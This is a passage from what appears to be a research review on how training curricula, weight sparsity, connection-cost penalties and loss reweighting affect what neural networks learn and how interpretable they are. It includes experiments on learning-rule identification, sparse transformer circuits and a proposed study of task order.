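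*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tests whether unified networks have a practical advantage. It fine-tunes networks on different targets in a repeating cycle and measures how well they retain the earlier ones. The hypothesis is that unified networks will have an advantage on targets that preserve a picture's regularities, but that both kinds of network will forget on an arbitrary target such as an X. Kashtan and Alon's result has a similar limit, because modularity emerged only when the goals had parts in common.

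Training a network by gradient descent on the skull's ancestors, in their original order, would separate the effect of that sequence from the effects of NEAT and human choice. Even if the sequence helped, the approach might be hard to apply elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues doubt that curricula alone can solve the problem, because nobody could work out the best order for everything a large model learns.

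### Using curricula to identify a learning rule

Curricula can also help researchers understand how a network learns, even if the finished network is no easier to interpret. *Curriculum Learning as a Tool to Uncover Learning Principles in the Brain* (Kepple, Engelken and Rajan, 2022) compared how different curricula affected learning speed, then used the pattern to infer the learning rule.

Recurrent networks of 350 tanh units were trained to decide whether more pulses had arrived on the left or the right. In the accumulation task, pulses arrived over 2.4 seconds and the network answered immediately afterwards. In the delayed task, pulses arrived over half a second and the network waited another half second before answering.

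The networks learned by one of two rules. Under the target rule, the loss depended only on the answer. The representational rule also required the network to keep a decodable running count of the difference between left and right:

L = Σ (z − z*)² + β Σ (D̂ − D)²

Here z is the network's output, z* the correct output, D the true difference so far, D̂ the difference decoded from the network's activity, and β the weight on the second term. For example, if eight pulses have arrived on the left and five on the right, a weighted sum of the unit activities should give a difference of three.

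Each curriculum made the task gradually harder in one way, by lengthening the period of pulses, lengthening the delay, or reducing the smallest difference between left and right. A network moved to the next step when it got 75 per cent of test trials right. The table gives the median number of weight updates needed to finish, with a limit of 500.

| Task and curriculum | Target rule | Representational rule |
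|---|---|---|
| Accumulation, no curriculum | 325 | 200 |
| Accumulation, longer pulse periods | 190 | No significant change |
| Accumulation, smaller differences | 134 | No significant change |
| Delayed, no curriculum | Not learned | Not learned |
| Delayed, longer delays | 154 | 150 |
| Delayed, smaller differences | No benefit | 226 |

The rules respond differently to the same curricula, so a simple classifier can identify the rule from learning times. With 20 networks for each curriculum, it was correct more than 90 per cent of the time.

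In the finished networks, two principal components captured at least 90 per cent of the variance in activity, the effective dimensionality was about 1.5, and the main component closely followed the difference between left and right. This was true under both rules and all the curricula that worked. A classifier using these features could not identify the rule, even with all the data.

This counts against the idea that a curriculum always changes the final representation, at least at the population level. Individual units could still have differed between curricula. The researchers also used the method to choose between two rules they had specified in advance. An animal might learn by a third rule that produces the same pattern of learning times.

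### Building the structure in

Researchers can also impose a simple structure directly. Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. After every update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 remained. They also limited how many units could be active at a time, to about one in four.

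At the same overall loss, the sparse networks' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks. The circuit that chooses between a single and a double quotation mark to close a piece of text needs only nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, another signals its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the text. Removing everything outside the circuits preserved performance on the tasks, while removing only the circuits severely impaired it. These removal tests provide much stronger evidence than a count of selective units.

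These networks are trained on a kind of schedule, starting with all the weights available and gradually tightening the limit on how many they can use. This schedule changes the constraint on the network but doesn't affect the order of the examples.

The main drawback is that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary networks of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a network of a given size, removing more weights makes its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. Larger networks improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. On more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions.

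Small circuits also take work to understand. The researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, even though they had chosen these circuits for looking simple. They describe circuit size as only a proxy for interpretability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) offers some support for the proxy, reporting that many of the remaining weights have roles that people can describe individually, unlike weights in ordinary networks.

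A gentler approach is to penalise long connections. If each unit has a position and d_ij is the distance between units i and j, training can minimise

L = L_task + λ Σ d_ij |w_ij|

A weight of 0.5 then adds 2λ to the loss if it spans a distance of 4, but only 0.5λ if it spans a distance of 1, so units that work together tend to be neighbours. If λ is too large, the network loses connections it needs. Hamidi and colleagues cite evolutionary work suggesting that pressure to reduce connection costs can similarly favour modular networks.

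Direct methods need not slow learning. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) adds a loss based on an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input, to encourage regular activity like that seen in Picbreeder networks. It reports that representations became more orderly and that transformers learned modular division in far fewer training steps.

Researchers can also discourage an unwanted computation by changing how much each error counts. In one of their experiments, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on sequences in which each number is the sum of the previous three:

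q_t = q_{t−1} + q_{t−2} + q_{t−3}

Subtracting the same equation for the previous step gives a shortcut that uses only two numbers:

q_t = 2q_{t−1} − q_{t−4}

The shortcut relies on a number from four steps back, so it does not work for the first prediction, but the network tended to learn it because it works for all the others. Chen and colleagues kept the examples and their order the same but gave the first prediction 40 times as much weight in the loss. The network then learned the intended rule instead, although it took longer to master the later predictions.

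### Isolating the effect of order

None of the experiments above changes only the order of tasks and then measures how easy the network is to interpret. Such a study would need many networks per schedule, all with the same design, total amount of training and final accuracy. It would also need a final phase of mixed training long enough to remove the effects of how recently each task was trained.

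Chen and colleagues trained networks on tagged sequences. When every number was visible during training, all four runs applied the tagged rule to the last two numbers, even after the researchers replaced the sequence with random numbers. When training hid a tenth of the numbers, half of the runs no longer did this consistently, although every number was visible during the test. Hiding numbers during training had made these networks harder to predict from a simple description.

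Researchers could train one group of networks with the hidden-number examples spread throughout training, and another on the same examples with the fully visible ones first. If more networks in the second group followed the simple rule at equal accuracy, the order would have made them easier to predict. Pruning both groups to the same loss would show whether the order also made their circuits smaller.
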